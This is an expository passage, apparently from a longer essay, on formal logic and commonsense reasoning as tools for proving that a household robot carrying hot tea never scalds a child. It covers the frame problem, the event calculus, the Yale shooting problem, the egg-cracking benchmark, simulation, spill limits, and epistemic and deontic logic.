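Then one assumes that Holding never changes in any other way. If the robot wasn't holding x and now is, it must have picked x up. If it was holding x and now isn't, it must have put x down:

¬Holding(x, s) ∧ Holding(x, do(a, s)) → a = pickup(x)
Holding(x, s) ∧ ¬Holding(x, do(a, s)) → a = putdown(x)

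The last formula combines many frame axioms into one, because it is equivalent to saying that a robot holding x is still holding it after any action except putting x down. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, an earlier paper that Reiter built on, has almost the same example and introduced the name "explanation closure" for such axioms.

Together the four formulas are equivalent to one (∨ means "or"):

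Holding(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = pickup(x) ∨ (Holding(x, s) ∧ a ≠ putdown(x))

The following is a successor-state axiom: the robot is holding x after an action exactly when it has just picked x up, or was already holding x and hasn't just put it down. With one such axiom per fluent, the description has 50 axioms instead of 1,500. They are usually short, because each mentions only the actions that affect its fluent.

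Now the robot picks up the cup and carries it to the living room. Picking it up makes Holding(c1) true. When the robot carries the cup, the second half of the formula keeps Holding(c1) true, because the robot was already holding the cup and didn't put it down. This step also needs an axiom that carrying and putting down are different actions. Otherwise, "carry" and "putdown" could be two names for the same action. Thirty actions form 435 pairs that each need such an axiom, though a program can generate them all. The description also needs its 30 precondition axioms.

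Reiter's solution works only "sometimes" because it depends on three assumptions. Each action must have a definite outcome, which rules out a bump that may or may not spill the tea. No action may make a fluent both true and false at once. Whoever writes the axioms must also have found every action that can change each fluent.

That last assumption is the dangerous one. Suppose one of the 30 actions is "bump", in which the child runs into the robot's arm, and the author forgot that a bump can knock the cup out of the gripper. The effect axioms alone entailed nothing about whether the robot still holds the cup after a bump, but the successor-state axiom entails that it does, because a bump isn't a put-down. If a colleague notices and adds a separate axiom that a bumped robot loses its cup, the two axioms contradict each other as soon as someone bumps a robot that is holding one. Like the engineers'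 statements about the thermos, they then entail that the robot never scalds anyone. The colleague has to rewrite the successor-state axiom for Holding instead, so that it ends in "a ≠ putdown(x) ∧ a ≠ bump".

Successor-state axioms also shorten the written description more than they reduce the computation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the problem of representing what stays the same from the problem of inferring it, and says these axioms solve only the first. A prover still has to carry every fact through every action. If the robot makes 1,000 small decisions while crossing the room, tracking 50 fluents can require applying an axiom 50,000 times.

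### Clock time and the event calculus

Carrying the tea takes perhaps twenty seconds, but the axioms above don't represent that time. The action carry(c1, livingRoom) leads directly from a situation with the cup in the kitchen to one with the cup in the living room. A scald would happen in between, but there is no situation for that interval. Brachman and Levesque point out that this version of the situation calculus also can't express when an action occurs or that two actions overlap.

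One remedy is to split carrying into "start carrying" and "stop carrying". The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, goes further and puts events on a timeline. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, describes it as a way to infer "what's true when" from what happens when and what actions do. The main axiom is:

Happens(a, t1) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬Clipped(t1, f, t2) → HoldsAt(f, t2)

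If an event starts a fluent f and nothing ends ("clips") f in the meantime, then f still holds later. If the robot grips the cup at 12:00:00 and does not let go until 12:00:20, it is holding the cup at 12:00:10, when the child runs past.

In Shanahan's axioms, a fact becomes true just after the event that starts it. If the specification is that nobody is scalded at any time up to and including 12:00:20, a scald at exactly 12:00:20 doesn't violate it, because the person counts as scalded only after that time.

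More elaborate versions handle events that take time, simultaneous events, continuous change and events with uncertain results. Shanahan illustrates the last of these with spinning the cylinder of a loaded revolver, after which the gun may or may not be loaded. Similarly, bumping a full cup may or may not spill it.

The situation calculus is convenient for comparing actions the robot might take, because each leads to its own future. The event calculus suits questions about a moment in the middle of a trip. But it works from a list of events, and its users normally assume that nothing else happens. If the list omits the child's run, it follows from that assumption that the child never runs into the robot, even though a real child could.

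### Indirect effects

The ramification problem is the problem of describing an action's indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. If there is a spoon in the cup, the robot also has to update its record of where the spoon is.

Forgetting an indirect effect can produce a false theorem. If carrying changes only the location of the thing carried, the axioms put the cup in the living room and leave the tea in the kitchen. A prover can then show that hot tea never enters the room where the child is playing. The corrected axiom is:

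At(x, p, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃y (a = carry(y, p) ∧ Along(x, y, s)) ∨ (At(x, p, s) ∧ ¬∃y ∃q (a = carry(y, q) ∧ Along(x, y, s)))

Here Along(x, y, s) means that x is y or is inside y in situation s. The tea and the spoon now arrive with the cup, but a tablecloth caught on the saucer still stays behind.

It would be more convenient to write general laws and let the prover work out the indirect effects, but an "if … then" in logic doesn't show which fact causes the other. For example, the law "if a cup is upside down and has no lid, it is empty" is logically equivalent to "if a cup is upside down and is not empty, it has a lid". Suppose the robot turns over a full, open cup, and the prover assumes that as few other facts change as possible. The law is satisfied if the cup becomes empty, but also if a lid appears from nowhere and the child stays dry. Each outcome requires only one extra change.

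The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same trouble with a car, where turning the key may start the engine or leave it off and make the battery go dead. Several researchers have therefore written such laws as statements of cause. For example, being upside down without a lid causes a cup to be empty, but being upside down and full doesn't cause it to have a lid.

### Endless preconditions

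The precondition axiom for picking up a cup listed three conditions, and its "if and only if" means there are no others. But the cup may be stuck to the table, the handle may be wet, the battery may be flat, or the child may be holding the other side. One can always think of another way for an action to fail, which is known as the qualification problem. McCarthy's example was the rule that turning the ignition key starts a car.

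For the tea robot, it matters just as much what happens when a condition isn't met. In *Planning with Individuals and Relations*, a textbook chapter, picking up an object makes "carrying" true and "sitting at" false only if the action's preconditions hold. Otherwise the object stays where it was, which is wrong if a cup with a wet handle slips and tips over. Other formalizations leave the result of an impossible action open. This is safer because a prover must then allow for tea spilling on the child's head, and can't prove anything useful until it has shown that every condition is met.

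A realistic description would lie somewhere in between. The encyclopedia article criticizes the standard formalisms for not distinguishing actions you can't attempt, such as boarding a plane in London when you are in Sydney, from actions you can attempt but that will fail, such as withdrawing money you don't have. It suggests a systematic theory of how actions fail. For the robot, this theory would have to include where the tea goes when an action fails.

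### Default rules and circumscription

Since nobody can list every exception, many researchers turned to default rules. In Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, a rule has the form "if you believe A, and B is consistent with your beliefs, then you conclude C". For example, if you believe the robot is holding the cup, and your beliefs don't rule out that it will still be holding the cup after the next action, you conclude that it will. Logicians call default logic nonmonotonic because new information can remove a conclusion, whereas adding an axiom in ordinary logic never does.

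McCarthy's circumscription, from the same year, is another way to reason with exceptions. One writes the general rule with an escape clause, using the predicate Ab for "abnormal":

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, do(a, s))

If a fact f holds in situation s, and nothing is abnormal about how action a affects f in s, then f still holds after a. The intention is that nothing is abnormal unless the axioms force it to be. Of the courses of events that the axioms allow, we therefore discard any whose abnormal cases include all those of another allowed course and at least one more. We then conclude whatever is true in all the remaining courses.

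Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, checked whether this gives the right answers. (McDermott is the researcher who proposed replacing suggestive names with meaningless ones.) Their example became famous as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots the person. The axioms are that loading makes the gun loaded, that shooting with a loaded gun kills the person and is abnormal with respect to staying alive, and that everything normal persists. Everyone expects the person to die, but the axioms allow another outcome that is just as normal by this measure:

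| | Expected outcome | Unintended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| After waiting | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormal case | shooting ends "alive" | waiting ends "loaded" |

In the unintended outcome, the gun unloads itself during the wait. That is abnormal, but the shot then has no effect, which avoids the other abnormality, the person's death. Each outcome has one abnormality, a different one in each, so circumscription keeps both outcomes. We can conclude only that the person died or the gun unloaded itself. Default logic has the same problem.

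The same thing happens if the robot fills a cup with hot tea, waits, and tips it over a child's hand. In one minimal outcome the tea scalds the child, and in another the tea vanishes during the wait. A prover that has to consider both can't prove that the child is safe. But according to Hanks and McDermott, Reiter saw default reasoning as choosing one coherent set of conclusions and working within it until new information forces a change. A program that works this way might choose the set in which the tea vanished, and report no scald.

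Hanks and McDermott concluded that the logics they had examined were inherently incapable of this kind of reasoning. That was too pessimistic. Shanahan's repair still uses circumscription, but applies it separately to what actions do and to which events happen. (His version has a sneeze instead of the wait.) In the original version, letting the wait unload the gun paid for itself by preventing an abnormal death later on. When one minimises the effects of actions by themselves, there is nothing to gain from this, because no later shot enters the comparison. The result is:

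Terminates(a, f, t) ↔ a = Shoot ∧ f = Alive ∧ HoldsAt(Loaded, t)

Only one event, a shot from a loaded gun, can make a fact false, and that fact is "alive". So the gun stays loaded until the shot, and the person dies. Another family of repairs treats a change as abnormal only if it has no cause. The gun becoming unloaded would be abnormal, because nothing causes it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, solutions like these have left the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". In simple cases like this one, Shanahan's repair amounts to an explicit list in ordinary logic, and he likens it to Reiter's successor-state axioms. It therefore has the same weakness. Anyone who leaves an effect off the list is in practice asserting that it doesn't occur.

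### Replacing "normally" in a proof

These methods are often good enough for planning, but a safety proof can't rest on a conclusion that new information may overturn. Suppose a program concludes that a robot will carry a cup of hot tea to the table without tipping it, because it has no evidence to the contrary. If the camera detects a marble on the floor when the robot is halfway across the room, the program correctly withdraws its conclusion, but the robot is already carrying the tea and could spill it.

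"A cup on a table normally stays where it is" and "a cup that a child pulls normally moves" are both good default rules, but if we delete "normally" and treat them as axioms, they contradict each other when a child pulls a cup that is on a table. Tammet (2020), in *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning*, expects contradictions in any commonsense knowledge base with a nontrivial structure, and proposes that a reasoner discard proofs of a contradiction that have no connection to the question. This may work for answering questions, but not for a safety proof.

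Sometimes an engineer can weaken a rule until it is always true, as with the rule that the child may move up to ten metres in any direction. Otherwise, the engineer has to write out the assumptions or bound the probability of an exception.

With the assumptions written out, the theorem becomes "if nobody touches the arm, the floor is clear, the cup has no crack, and so on, then the robot never scalds anyone". A new fact can show that the theorem doesn't apply, but can't make it false. However, each added assumption can reduce the number of trips the theorem covers. If there are 20 assumptions and each fails on one trip in a thousand, up to 2 per cent of trips fall outside the theorem. For a robot that makes ten trips a day, that could be one trip every five days. The robot also needs some way to detect that an assumption has failed and something safe to do next, and stopping abruptly with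 a full cup isn't safe. An assumption like "nothing unexpected happens" would shorten the list, but it would also exclude cases such as a child running into the robot.

A bound on probability can cover those trips too. The sum of the probabilities of all the known exceptions is a valid upper bound on the chance that any of them occurs, even if they tend to occur together. However, this approach needs a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault occurs less than once in a million trips, one needs to observe about three million trips without it, in homes like the ones where the robot will work. At ten trips a day, this would take one robot about 800 years, or a thousand robots about ten months.

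Tammet believes that in most cases nobody can adequately measure the uncertainty of commonsense knowledge. The paper's basic method uses rough confidence values and multiplies them as if the statements were independent. For safety devices, multiplying can greatly understate the risk of failures happening together. Suppose the cup's lid and the robot's grip each fail on one trip in a thousand. Both fail together once in a million trips if the failures are independent, but once in a thousand if a collision with the child causes both.

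## Writing down objects, liquids and containers

A successor-state axiom can record that the robot is holding a full cup. Whether the tea stays in the cup also depends on how wide the cup is, how far the tea is below the rim, how sharply the robot brakes and whether there is a lid.

Even the effect of waiting depends on the object. Miller and Morgenstern's *Common Sense Problem Page*, an online collection of test problems, includes Patrick Hayes's variation on the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, heats a branding iron until it glows, or fills a small clay cup with a volatile poison. The problem is to work out whether the object can still harm a turkey after something else happens to it. After two years in a locked safe, the gun is probably still loaded, the iron is cold and the poison has probably evaporated. Most people can work this out, but a formal description needs a different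 axiom about waiting for each object.

### Reasoning without measurements

Newton's laws describe how a cup falls, and the equations of fluid flow describe how the tea moves. Davis adds that ordinary three-dimensional geometry can, in principle, define every spatial relation needed for commonsense reasoning. But using these equations requires numbers, and people can reason about everyday objects without them. Another problem in Miller and Morgenstern's collection is about a gardener who ties a delicate plant to a stake to protect it from the wind. Would a rubber band or a cobweb work instead of string? What if the stake were also string? Most people can answer without knowing how stiff the stem is or how hard the wind blows.

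A robot often has equally little information. It sees the near side of a cup, has to guess the rest, and may not be able to tell china from plastic.

The Region Connection Calculus describes shapes without measuring them, and Davis calls it probably the most extensively studied theory of its kind. It has eight possible relations between two regions, such as "disconnected", "touching only at the boundary" and "overlapping". Regions that move continuously can't go from disconnected to overlapping without touching first. To show that tea never scalds the child, it would therefore be enough to show that the tea and the child's skin stay disconnected. However, these relations can't express that the tea is in the cup, because tea in a cup and a drip on the outside both touch the china without overlapping it.

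The English word "in" is as ambiguous as "contains", so using it as a predicate doesn't help. Davis's examples include soup in a bowl, Boise in Idaho and a crack in a bowl.

### Hayes's plan for one large theory

In a 1978 manifesto, Hayes proposed that researchers write down all of naive physics, meaning what people believe about the physical world without having studied it. He wanted a single theory that covered the full range of everyday phenomena in reasonable detail.

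He also wanted many axioms per concept. A symbol that occurs in only one axiom can mean almost anything, just as P1 could mean either "is a cup" or "is a spoon". Each further axiom rules out some of the possible meanings.

Hayes proposed dividing the work among a committee. Each member would take a cluster of related concepts, such as support, measuring scales or liquids, and the committee would meet occasionally to fit the clusters together. Nobody would write a program until the theory was largely complete, because Hayes feared the shortcuts needed to make a program run would distort the theory.

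Hayes worked out the liquids cluster himself. Liquids are hard to describe in logic because they don't stay in separate pieces. If you pour half a cup of tea into another half-full cup, you can no longer tell the two portions apart. Hayes used what he called histories, which are regions of space-time. The history of a spill, for instance, starts at the rim of the cup, includes the falling stream and ends with a puddle.

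Davis lists, as one of the conclusions that Hayes justified, that a bath with no open drain eventually overflows if water keeps flowing into it. Roughly, the water can't vanish or drain away, and the bath can hold only so much, so some of the water must go over the edge. This doesn't depend on the shape of the bath or the exact rate of flow. But a formal version has to rule out a tap that delivers one litre in the first minute, half a litre in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, because such a tap never delivers more than two litres in total, even though it never stops.

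Many researchers admired the manifesto, but hardly anyone followed it, and the committee never met. One difficulty was deciding what belongs in naive physics. Hayes told of a two-hour debate about whether a picture hanging on the wall is in the room.

A safety engineer would also object that a faithful record of naive physics ought to include false beliefs, which a safety proof can't use. For example, some people believe that a ball leaving a circular track will keep moving in a circle.

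### Davis's small theories

In 1998, Davis argued for building small theories of "microworlds", each covering a narrow range of physical behaviour. His method starts with conclusions that everyone finds obvious and accepts any correct theory from which they follow, even one that uses concepts taught in school. For example, the thinner you roll out dough, the more biscuits you can cut from it, because the dough's volume is fixed and equals its area times its average thickness. The same rule implies that 200 millilitres of spilled tea, spread one millimetre deep, covers a fifth of a square metre.

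One of Davis's microworlds is about cutting solid objects. A blade destroys whatever material it passes through, and if the rest is no longer connected, each piece becomes a new object. Davis used the theory's eight physical axioms and geometry to prove that a blade that starts outside an object can't carve a cavity enclosed by the object. The theory has no forces, so it allows a blunt blade to cut through even a hard material like steel.

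Small theories are easier to keep consistent. Davis first defines a mathematical model, such as solid shapes moving through space, and then writes axioms that are true in it. Axioms that are all true in the same model can't contradict each other.

Small theories can be hard to combine. Davis also had a theory of string, which assumed that a string has a circular cross-section everywhere, but a partly cut string has a notch in it. The two theories therefore contradict each other as soon as anyone starts cutting a string, although everybody knows that the result is two shorter strings. This shouldn't happen under Hayes's plan, because each axiom has to be true of the whole everyday world from the start, so a correct axiom never needs changing.

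Davis's approach is more practical for the tea robot, since the proof only has to cover one home and a few kinds of accident. But some accidents require two theories. If a cup cracks and hot tea runs out, for example, the engineer needs a theory of liquids, which may only cover cups that keep their shape, and a theory of breakage, which may leave out liquids.

### Cracking an egg

In 1997, Davis contributed a problem to the collection that became the standard test for this kind of work. A cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the two halves of the shell apart. The contents fall gently into the bowl with the yolk unbroken, and the cook still holds the shell. The task is to describe this formally so that the outcome follows from the cook's actions.

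The problem also has variants. In some, the task is to predict what happens if the cook hits the egg very quickly or very slowly, puts it in the bowl and presses steadily, or cracks it and tries to peel it. In others, the bowl is made of paper or soft clay, is smaller than the egg, or is upside down. The egg may also be hard-boiled, or the cook may use a coconut or an M&M instead.

Miller and Morgenstern require an acceptable solution to handle a wide range of variants and to contain a core that can be reused for other problems. McCarthy calls the first property elaboration tolerance. A description is elaboration tolerant if people can adapt it to new circumstances with small additions, without rewriting what is already there.

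A simplified axiom shows how a variant can cause trouble:

Egg(e) ∧ Cracked(e) ∧ Over(e, b) → FallsInto(contents(e), b)

The axiom "if e is a cracked egg and is over bowl b, its contents fall into b" entails nothing about a coconut, because a coconut isn't an egg. But it wrongly entails that the contents fall into the bowl when a cracked egg over it is hard-boiled, or when the bowl is upside down. To repair the axiom, one has to add the conditions that the egg is raw and the bowl is upright, and then check every proof that used the old version.

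Three logicians, Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan, worked on the problem independently and wrote up their first solutions in 1998. Lifschitz described his as an exercise. Morgenstern's full version, published in 2001, takes up 52 journal pages. Kunze, Dolha and colleagues, who propose a rival approach in their 2011 paper *Simulation-based Temporal Projection of Everyday Robot Object Manipulation*, say it has roughly 70 axioms.

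Shanahan's 2004 version, *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, is 25 pages long and uses the event calculus. Shanahan presents it as work in the spirit of Hayes and complains that most researchers in the field invent new logics and study their properties but make little effort to describe anything with them. Shanahan also asks how a robot could connect its logical symbols to real eggs.

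All three aimed to justify the ordinary outcome, and the variants proved harder. Kunze and colleagues report that Morgenstern's theory can't handle a very quick or slow impact, an upside-down bowl, a hard-boiled egg, a coconut, an M&M, steady pressure or peeling without being extended. They don't mention the paper bowl, the clay bowl or the bowl smaller than the egg, so the theory may handle those. Johnston and Williams (2007), in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, call all three solutions brittle without going through the variants one by one. Like Kunze and colleagues, they were promoting an alternative, so both verdicts come from competitors. Still, Davis suggested that very few problems in the collection could be solved without considerable simplification. The two he considered solvable were about planning a surprise birthday present and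 rabbits in a pen.

Variants of a task come up all the time in a household. The family buys paper cups for a party, somebody leaves a spoon in the tea, or the robot has to carry soup. If 70 axioms about one egg don't extend to a hard-boiled egg, an engineer should expect to revise the tea axioms after many of these changes, and to redo the proof each time.

### Containers

Davis, Marcus and colleagues had more success with conclusions that require very little information. If you shake a closed can that is half full of sand, the sand stays inside, because it starts there, moves continuously and can't pass through the walls. Davis calls this inference straightforward in logic. It holds for any number of grains and however hard you shake the can, as long as the can stays closed and intact.

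Some of this work is also elaboration tolerant. Davis showed that if you have a few small objects and a large open box, you can move the objects to a new place by loading them into the box and carrying it upright. Davis reports that much of the same knowledge also works for boxes with lids, boxes with small holes and trays. (Small holes are a different matter for tea, because an apple can't get through a hole smaller than itself, but tea can.)

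The easiest way to prove that the robot won't spill the tea may therefore be to give it a closed flask. Like the sand in the can, the tea stays inside however the robot tilts or brakes, as long as the lid is on and the flask is unbroken, so nobody has to measure how the tea moves. The proof no longer applies once somebody opens the flask to drink.

The container axioms make strong assumptions about everything else in the room. *Radically Incomplete Reasoning about Containers* includes the condition that if nobody is handling any object and nothing is falling, then nothing moves except the agent. This is false in general, as the paper acknowledges, since a marble can go on rolling after someone lets go of it. The axioms can still be consistent with Newton's laws if the agent never moves objects in a way that would make the axioms false. An engineer can program a robot to follow this restriction,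 but the child may still break it.

Other results cover open cups. In one that Davis lists, if you lift a partly full cup over an open pail and tilt it far enough, some of the water pours into the pail. This is useful for a robot that has to pour, but avoiding spills requires knowing how far the cup can tilt before any liquid comes out, and the result doesn't give that limit.

### Simulation

Instead of reasoning from axioms, a computer can simulate what happens, as the physics engine of a video game does. Johnston and Williams modeled an eggshell as 60 points joined by 90 springy links. At each short time step, their program applies gravity, momentum and the forces in the links, and a link snaps if it stretches too far. When they dropped the simulated egg on a table, a crack spread along the shell, although the program contained no definition of a crack.

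Many variants only require different numbers, such as a higher stiffness for a stronger shell or a higher speed for a faster impact. Mistakes are also easy to see. Johnston and Williams noticed that they had forgotten friction when an egg slid across the floor forever. Their impression was that the logical approach was orders of magnitude harder, but they didn't formally compare the two. The most tedious part of building the simulation was adjusting the shell until it cracked as expected when they dropped it. Because they tuned the program to produce the crack, it is weak evidence about real eggs.

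Kunze and colleagues simulated a two-armed robot in more detail. Their system takes descriptions of objects from a knowledge base built on OpenCyc, runs a simulation, and translates the record of it into statements like those of the event calculus. In one experiment, the robot tried to pick up an egg with 12 levels of grip force. Four were too weak, three worked and five crushed the egg. In another, the robot cracked the egg and tried to pull the shell apart, but in most trials its grippers crushed the egg completely.

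Pouring went better. Kunze and colleagues had the robot pour liquid into a sound cup, a cup with holes, an upside-down cup and a cup that was already full, and the results were sensible. Water poured onto the upside-down cup ended up partly on the table, while honey stayed on the cup. (They represented the thickness of the honey by giving it a different value for friction.)

These are impressive answers to "what would happen if?", but each run covers only one case, and a safety proof has to cover them all. Suppose six quantities are uncertain, such as the fill level, the speed of the robot and the position of the child. Trying 100 values of each in every combination takes a trillion runs, or about 32,000 years at one run per second, and an accident could still happen at a value in between. A simulator also needs a definite value for every property it models. If the knowledge base doesn't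 specify an object's mass or rigidity, Kunze and colleagues' system uses a default value, whereas a prover would have to allow for every value the axioms permit.

Davis and Marcus gave other examples of problems that are poorly suited to simulation. A simulation of the can of sand has to specify the shape and position of every grain and then follow every collision. Davis also describes a child knocking over a tower of blocks. The beginning and end are simple, but the collisions in between are very hard to predict, and nobody cares about them. A logical description can skip most of this, but its axioms still have to limit what can happen between the beginning and the end, or they will allow the blocks to turn into hummingbirds or reach Mach 3.

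The same approach works for a falling cup. If tea leaves the rim 80 centimetres above the floor at no more than two metres per second, each drop lands within 91 centimetres of the spot directly below, ignoring air resistance and splashing. This one calculation covers every drop, which no simulation could do by following drops individually.

Newer simulators learn from data, so engineers don't have to choose all the numbers by hand. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned to predict what happens next from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 60 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up unfamiliar objects. A learned simulator may well predict spills better than a hand-built one. But a proof needs a limit on how wrong the simulator can be about the next cup, and a low average error doesn't provide one.

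### How far the cup can tilt

For an ordinary open cup, one can calculate a limit. Suppose the cup is a cylinder with a radius r of 4 centimetres, and the tea is h = 1 centimetre below the rim. If the robot tilts the cup slowly, the surface of the tea stays level. Relative to the cup, the surface pivots about its centre, falling on one side and rising on the other. At an angle θ it has risen by r × tan θ at the wall, so the tea reaches the rim when

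tan θ = h / r = 1 / 4 = 0.25

which is a tilt of about 14 degrees. (The tea must be at least a centimetre deep, or the surface would meet the bottom of the cup first.)

Braking has the same effect on an upright cup. Under a steady sideways acceleration a, the surface settles at a slope of a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The tea reaches the rim when a/g = 0.25, at about 2.5 m/s². The two effects add up, so if the cup already leans by 5 degrees toward the side where the tea rises, about 1.6 m/s² is enough.

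As an axiom for an upright cup, this becomes

Intact(c) ∧ Upright(c, t) ∧ Settled(c, t) ∧ accel(c, t) < g × h / r → ¬Spills(c, t)

where Settled(c, t) means that the acceleration has been steady for long enough that the tea is no longer moving in the cup.

The robot can use the axiom with bounds instead of exact measurements. If the radius is at most 4.2 centimetres and the tea is at least 0.8 centimetres below the rim, calculating with those two values lowers the limits to about 11 degrees and 1.9 m/s², which hold for every cup within the bounds. This is a sound over-approximation, and its only drawback is that the robot moves somewhat more slowly.

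The mathematics is easy to check by computer. PhysLean is an open-source project to write textbook physics in Lean, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). By 2025 it included parts of mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum theory. With a library like this, an engineer can be sure that the limit follows from the equations, but the equations might not describe this particular cup if it fails to meet the conditions in the axiom.

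"Intact" excludes a cracked cup, which can leak without tilting. The crack may be on the side the robot can't see, or may open only when hot tea goes in.

"Settled" excludes sloshing. When the robot brakes suddenly, the tea swings past its new level and can briefly rise almost twice as high, so the limit for a single sudden stop is closer to 1.2 m/s². Repeated jolts are worse because small waves can build up into a spill when the jolts nearly match the tea's natural rhythm. Tea 8 centimetres deep rocks back and forth about 3.4 times per second, and a robot that drives at half a metre per second over tiles 15 centimetres wide gets 3.3 jolts per second, which is close enough to cause this.

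The limit on acceleration doesn't cover hard bumps, because the robot controls its braking but not collisions. If a running child hits the arm and changes the cup's speed by half a metre per second within a twentieth of a second, the cup accelerates at 10 m/s², four times the limit.

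## Writing down people, beliefs and rules

Whether a running child hits the robot's arm depends partly on what the child has noticed, what the child wants and what the parents have forbidden. If a formal description could capture these things, a proof might show that the child will keep out of the way.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

The standard logic of knowledge goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. This logic represents what people know by the situations, or possible worlds, that they can't rule out. Suppose the child has seen the robot leave the kitchen with a cup but hasn't seen what is in it. The cup contains tea in some of the worlds the child can't rule out and milk in others, but the robot is holding a cup in all of them. So the child knows that the robot is holding a cup, but not that the cup contains tea.

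Logicians write Kφ for "the child knows that φ", which is true when φ is true in every world the child can't rule out. Two of the axioms are:

K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ)
Kφ → φ

The first axiom means that a child who knows an if-then statement, and knows that its condition holds, also knows the conclusion. The second means that whatever the child knows is true. The logic of belief keeps the first axiom but drops the second, because people can believe false things.

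This leads to a problem called logical omniscience. If φ entails ψ, then ψ is true in every world where φ is true, so anyone who believes φ also believes ψ, however long the proof. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win.

For the tea robot, this error is dangerous because it can lead to a proof that the child is safe when the child isn't. Suppose the child believes that the tea came from the kettle a minute ago, that the kettle was boiling, that boiled water stays hot for several minutes, and that touching hot things hurts. In this logic, the child then also believes that touching the tea will hurt. If an engineer adds the plausible axiom that nobody does what they believe will hurt them, a prover can show that the child never reaches into the cup. But a real three-year-old can hold all four beliefs without concluding that the tea will hurt,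 and so might reach in.

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added a notion of awareness to the logic of belief, so that people believe only the consequences they are aware of. But someone still has to specify what a three-year-old is aware of. Another approach is to treat beliefs as a plain list of sentences, with no automatic consequences. Then a child who believes that the ball is behind the sofa, and that the sofa is by the door, might never look by the door. Logic can't settle which conclusions a particular child will draw, because that is a question about psychology.

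### Fourteen hundred axioms about minds

Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, of the University of Southern California, tried to formalise the everyday psychology that people use to explain one another. *Formalizations of Commonsense Psychology* (Gordon and Hobbs, 2004) argues that theories of people had barely got beyond simple notions of belief and intention, while research on reasoning about physical systems had made great progress.

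Gordon and Hobbs began by finding out which concepts a theory would need. Gordon had analysed strategies that people use in fields ranging from business to warfare, and sorted the concepts in them into areas. Thirty of these areas, with 635 concepts, were about psychology, including memory and planning. The two then collected English expressions for each area and revised the list to 528 concepts. They wrote axioms only after this. Hobbs recounts that they drafted the psychology first, then wrote background theories for concepts the axioms relied on, such as sets, scales, causality and time. Their 2017 book has 1,400 axioms in 29 psychological and 16 background theories.

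One axiom about goals looks like this:

Goal(a, e2) ∧ Cause(e1, e2) → Goal(a, e1)

or "if a has the goal e2, and e1 causes e2, then e1 is also a goal of a". Hobbs and Gordon, in *Axiomatizing Complex Concepts from Fundamentals*, offer this as a first version to be improved step by step. It does need improving, since a child who wants the biscuit on the table may not know that pulling the tablecloth would bring it down.

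Many of Hobbs and Gordon's axioms are default rules with a condition, "etc", which stands for everything else that must be true for the conclusion to follow. They compare it to the negation of McCarthy's "abnormal".

Gordon tested this style of reasoning on 100 problems inspired by a 1944 psychology experiment. In that experiment, people watched a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a door, and they described the shapes as characters with feelings and plans. Each problem describes a few similar events and offers two explanations, one of which human raters had unanimously judged to be right.

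*Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior* (Gordon, 2016) uses abduction, which means looking for assumptions that would entail what happened. In one problem, the circle runs up and pushes the small triangle, and the big triangle chases the circle. The program assumes that the circle wanted to attack the small triangle and that the big triangle likes the small one. Together with the axioms, these assumptions entail that the big triangle is angry and chases the circle. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the assumptions, including the "etc" conditions, and gets 0.000054, which is higher than the result for the other explanation, that the big triangle wants to say hello.

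The program got 91 of the 100 problems right, where guessing would get about 50. But Gordon had written 136 axioms specifically for these problems and set the probabilities by intuition, and he says the success owes much to this. The score is therefore weak evidence about how the 1,400 axioms in the book would do on new cases. Seven of the nine failures were about how characters would feel as a result of the events. The program searches for causes of what it has observed, not for feelings that come afterwards.

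The tea robot has to reason forward, from the child's state of mind to the child's next move. Gordon's axioms leave that move largely undetermined. In the chase example, an angry character chases the other with a probability of only 0.2.

### What one ought to do after breaking a rule

Parents may try to make the child more predictable with a rule, such as no running near the robot. Deontic logic, which Georg Henrik von Wright introduced in its modern form in 1951, adds symbols for obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F). *PolicyKG* (2026), a system for translating institutional policies into logic, gives the example "Students must register before classes begin":

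∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes)))

In the standard version, Oφ is true when φ is true in every ideal world, where everybody does what they ought to. The logic has no axiom Oφ → φ, because people break rules, so the parents' rule doesn't entail anything about whether the child will run. The logic instead has the axiom Oφ → Pφ, which means that whatever is obligatory is permitted, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

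In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a problem with rules about what to do after breaking a rule. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. There is nothing contradictory about this story. A tea robot that has to sound an alarm after a spill has rules of the same form:

1. O(¬Spill)
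2. O(¬Spill → ¬Alarm)
3. Spill → O(Alarm)
4. Spill

Lines 1 and 2 entail that the robot ought not to sound the alarm, because no ideal world has a spill or an alarm. Lines 3 and 4 entail that it ought to sound the alarm. Sounding the alarm is therefore both obligatory and forbidden, which is a contradiction.

Rewriting line 2 or line 3 removes the contradiction, but neither new translation is faithful, because each English sentence adds something that the others don't, while the new line follows from one of the others. If we change line 2 to ¬Spill → O(¬Alarm), it follows from line 4, because an "if … then" with a false condition is true. If we change line 3 to O(Spill → Alarm), it follows from line 1 for a similar reason, and so does O(Spill → ¬Alarm).

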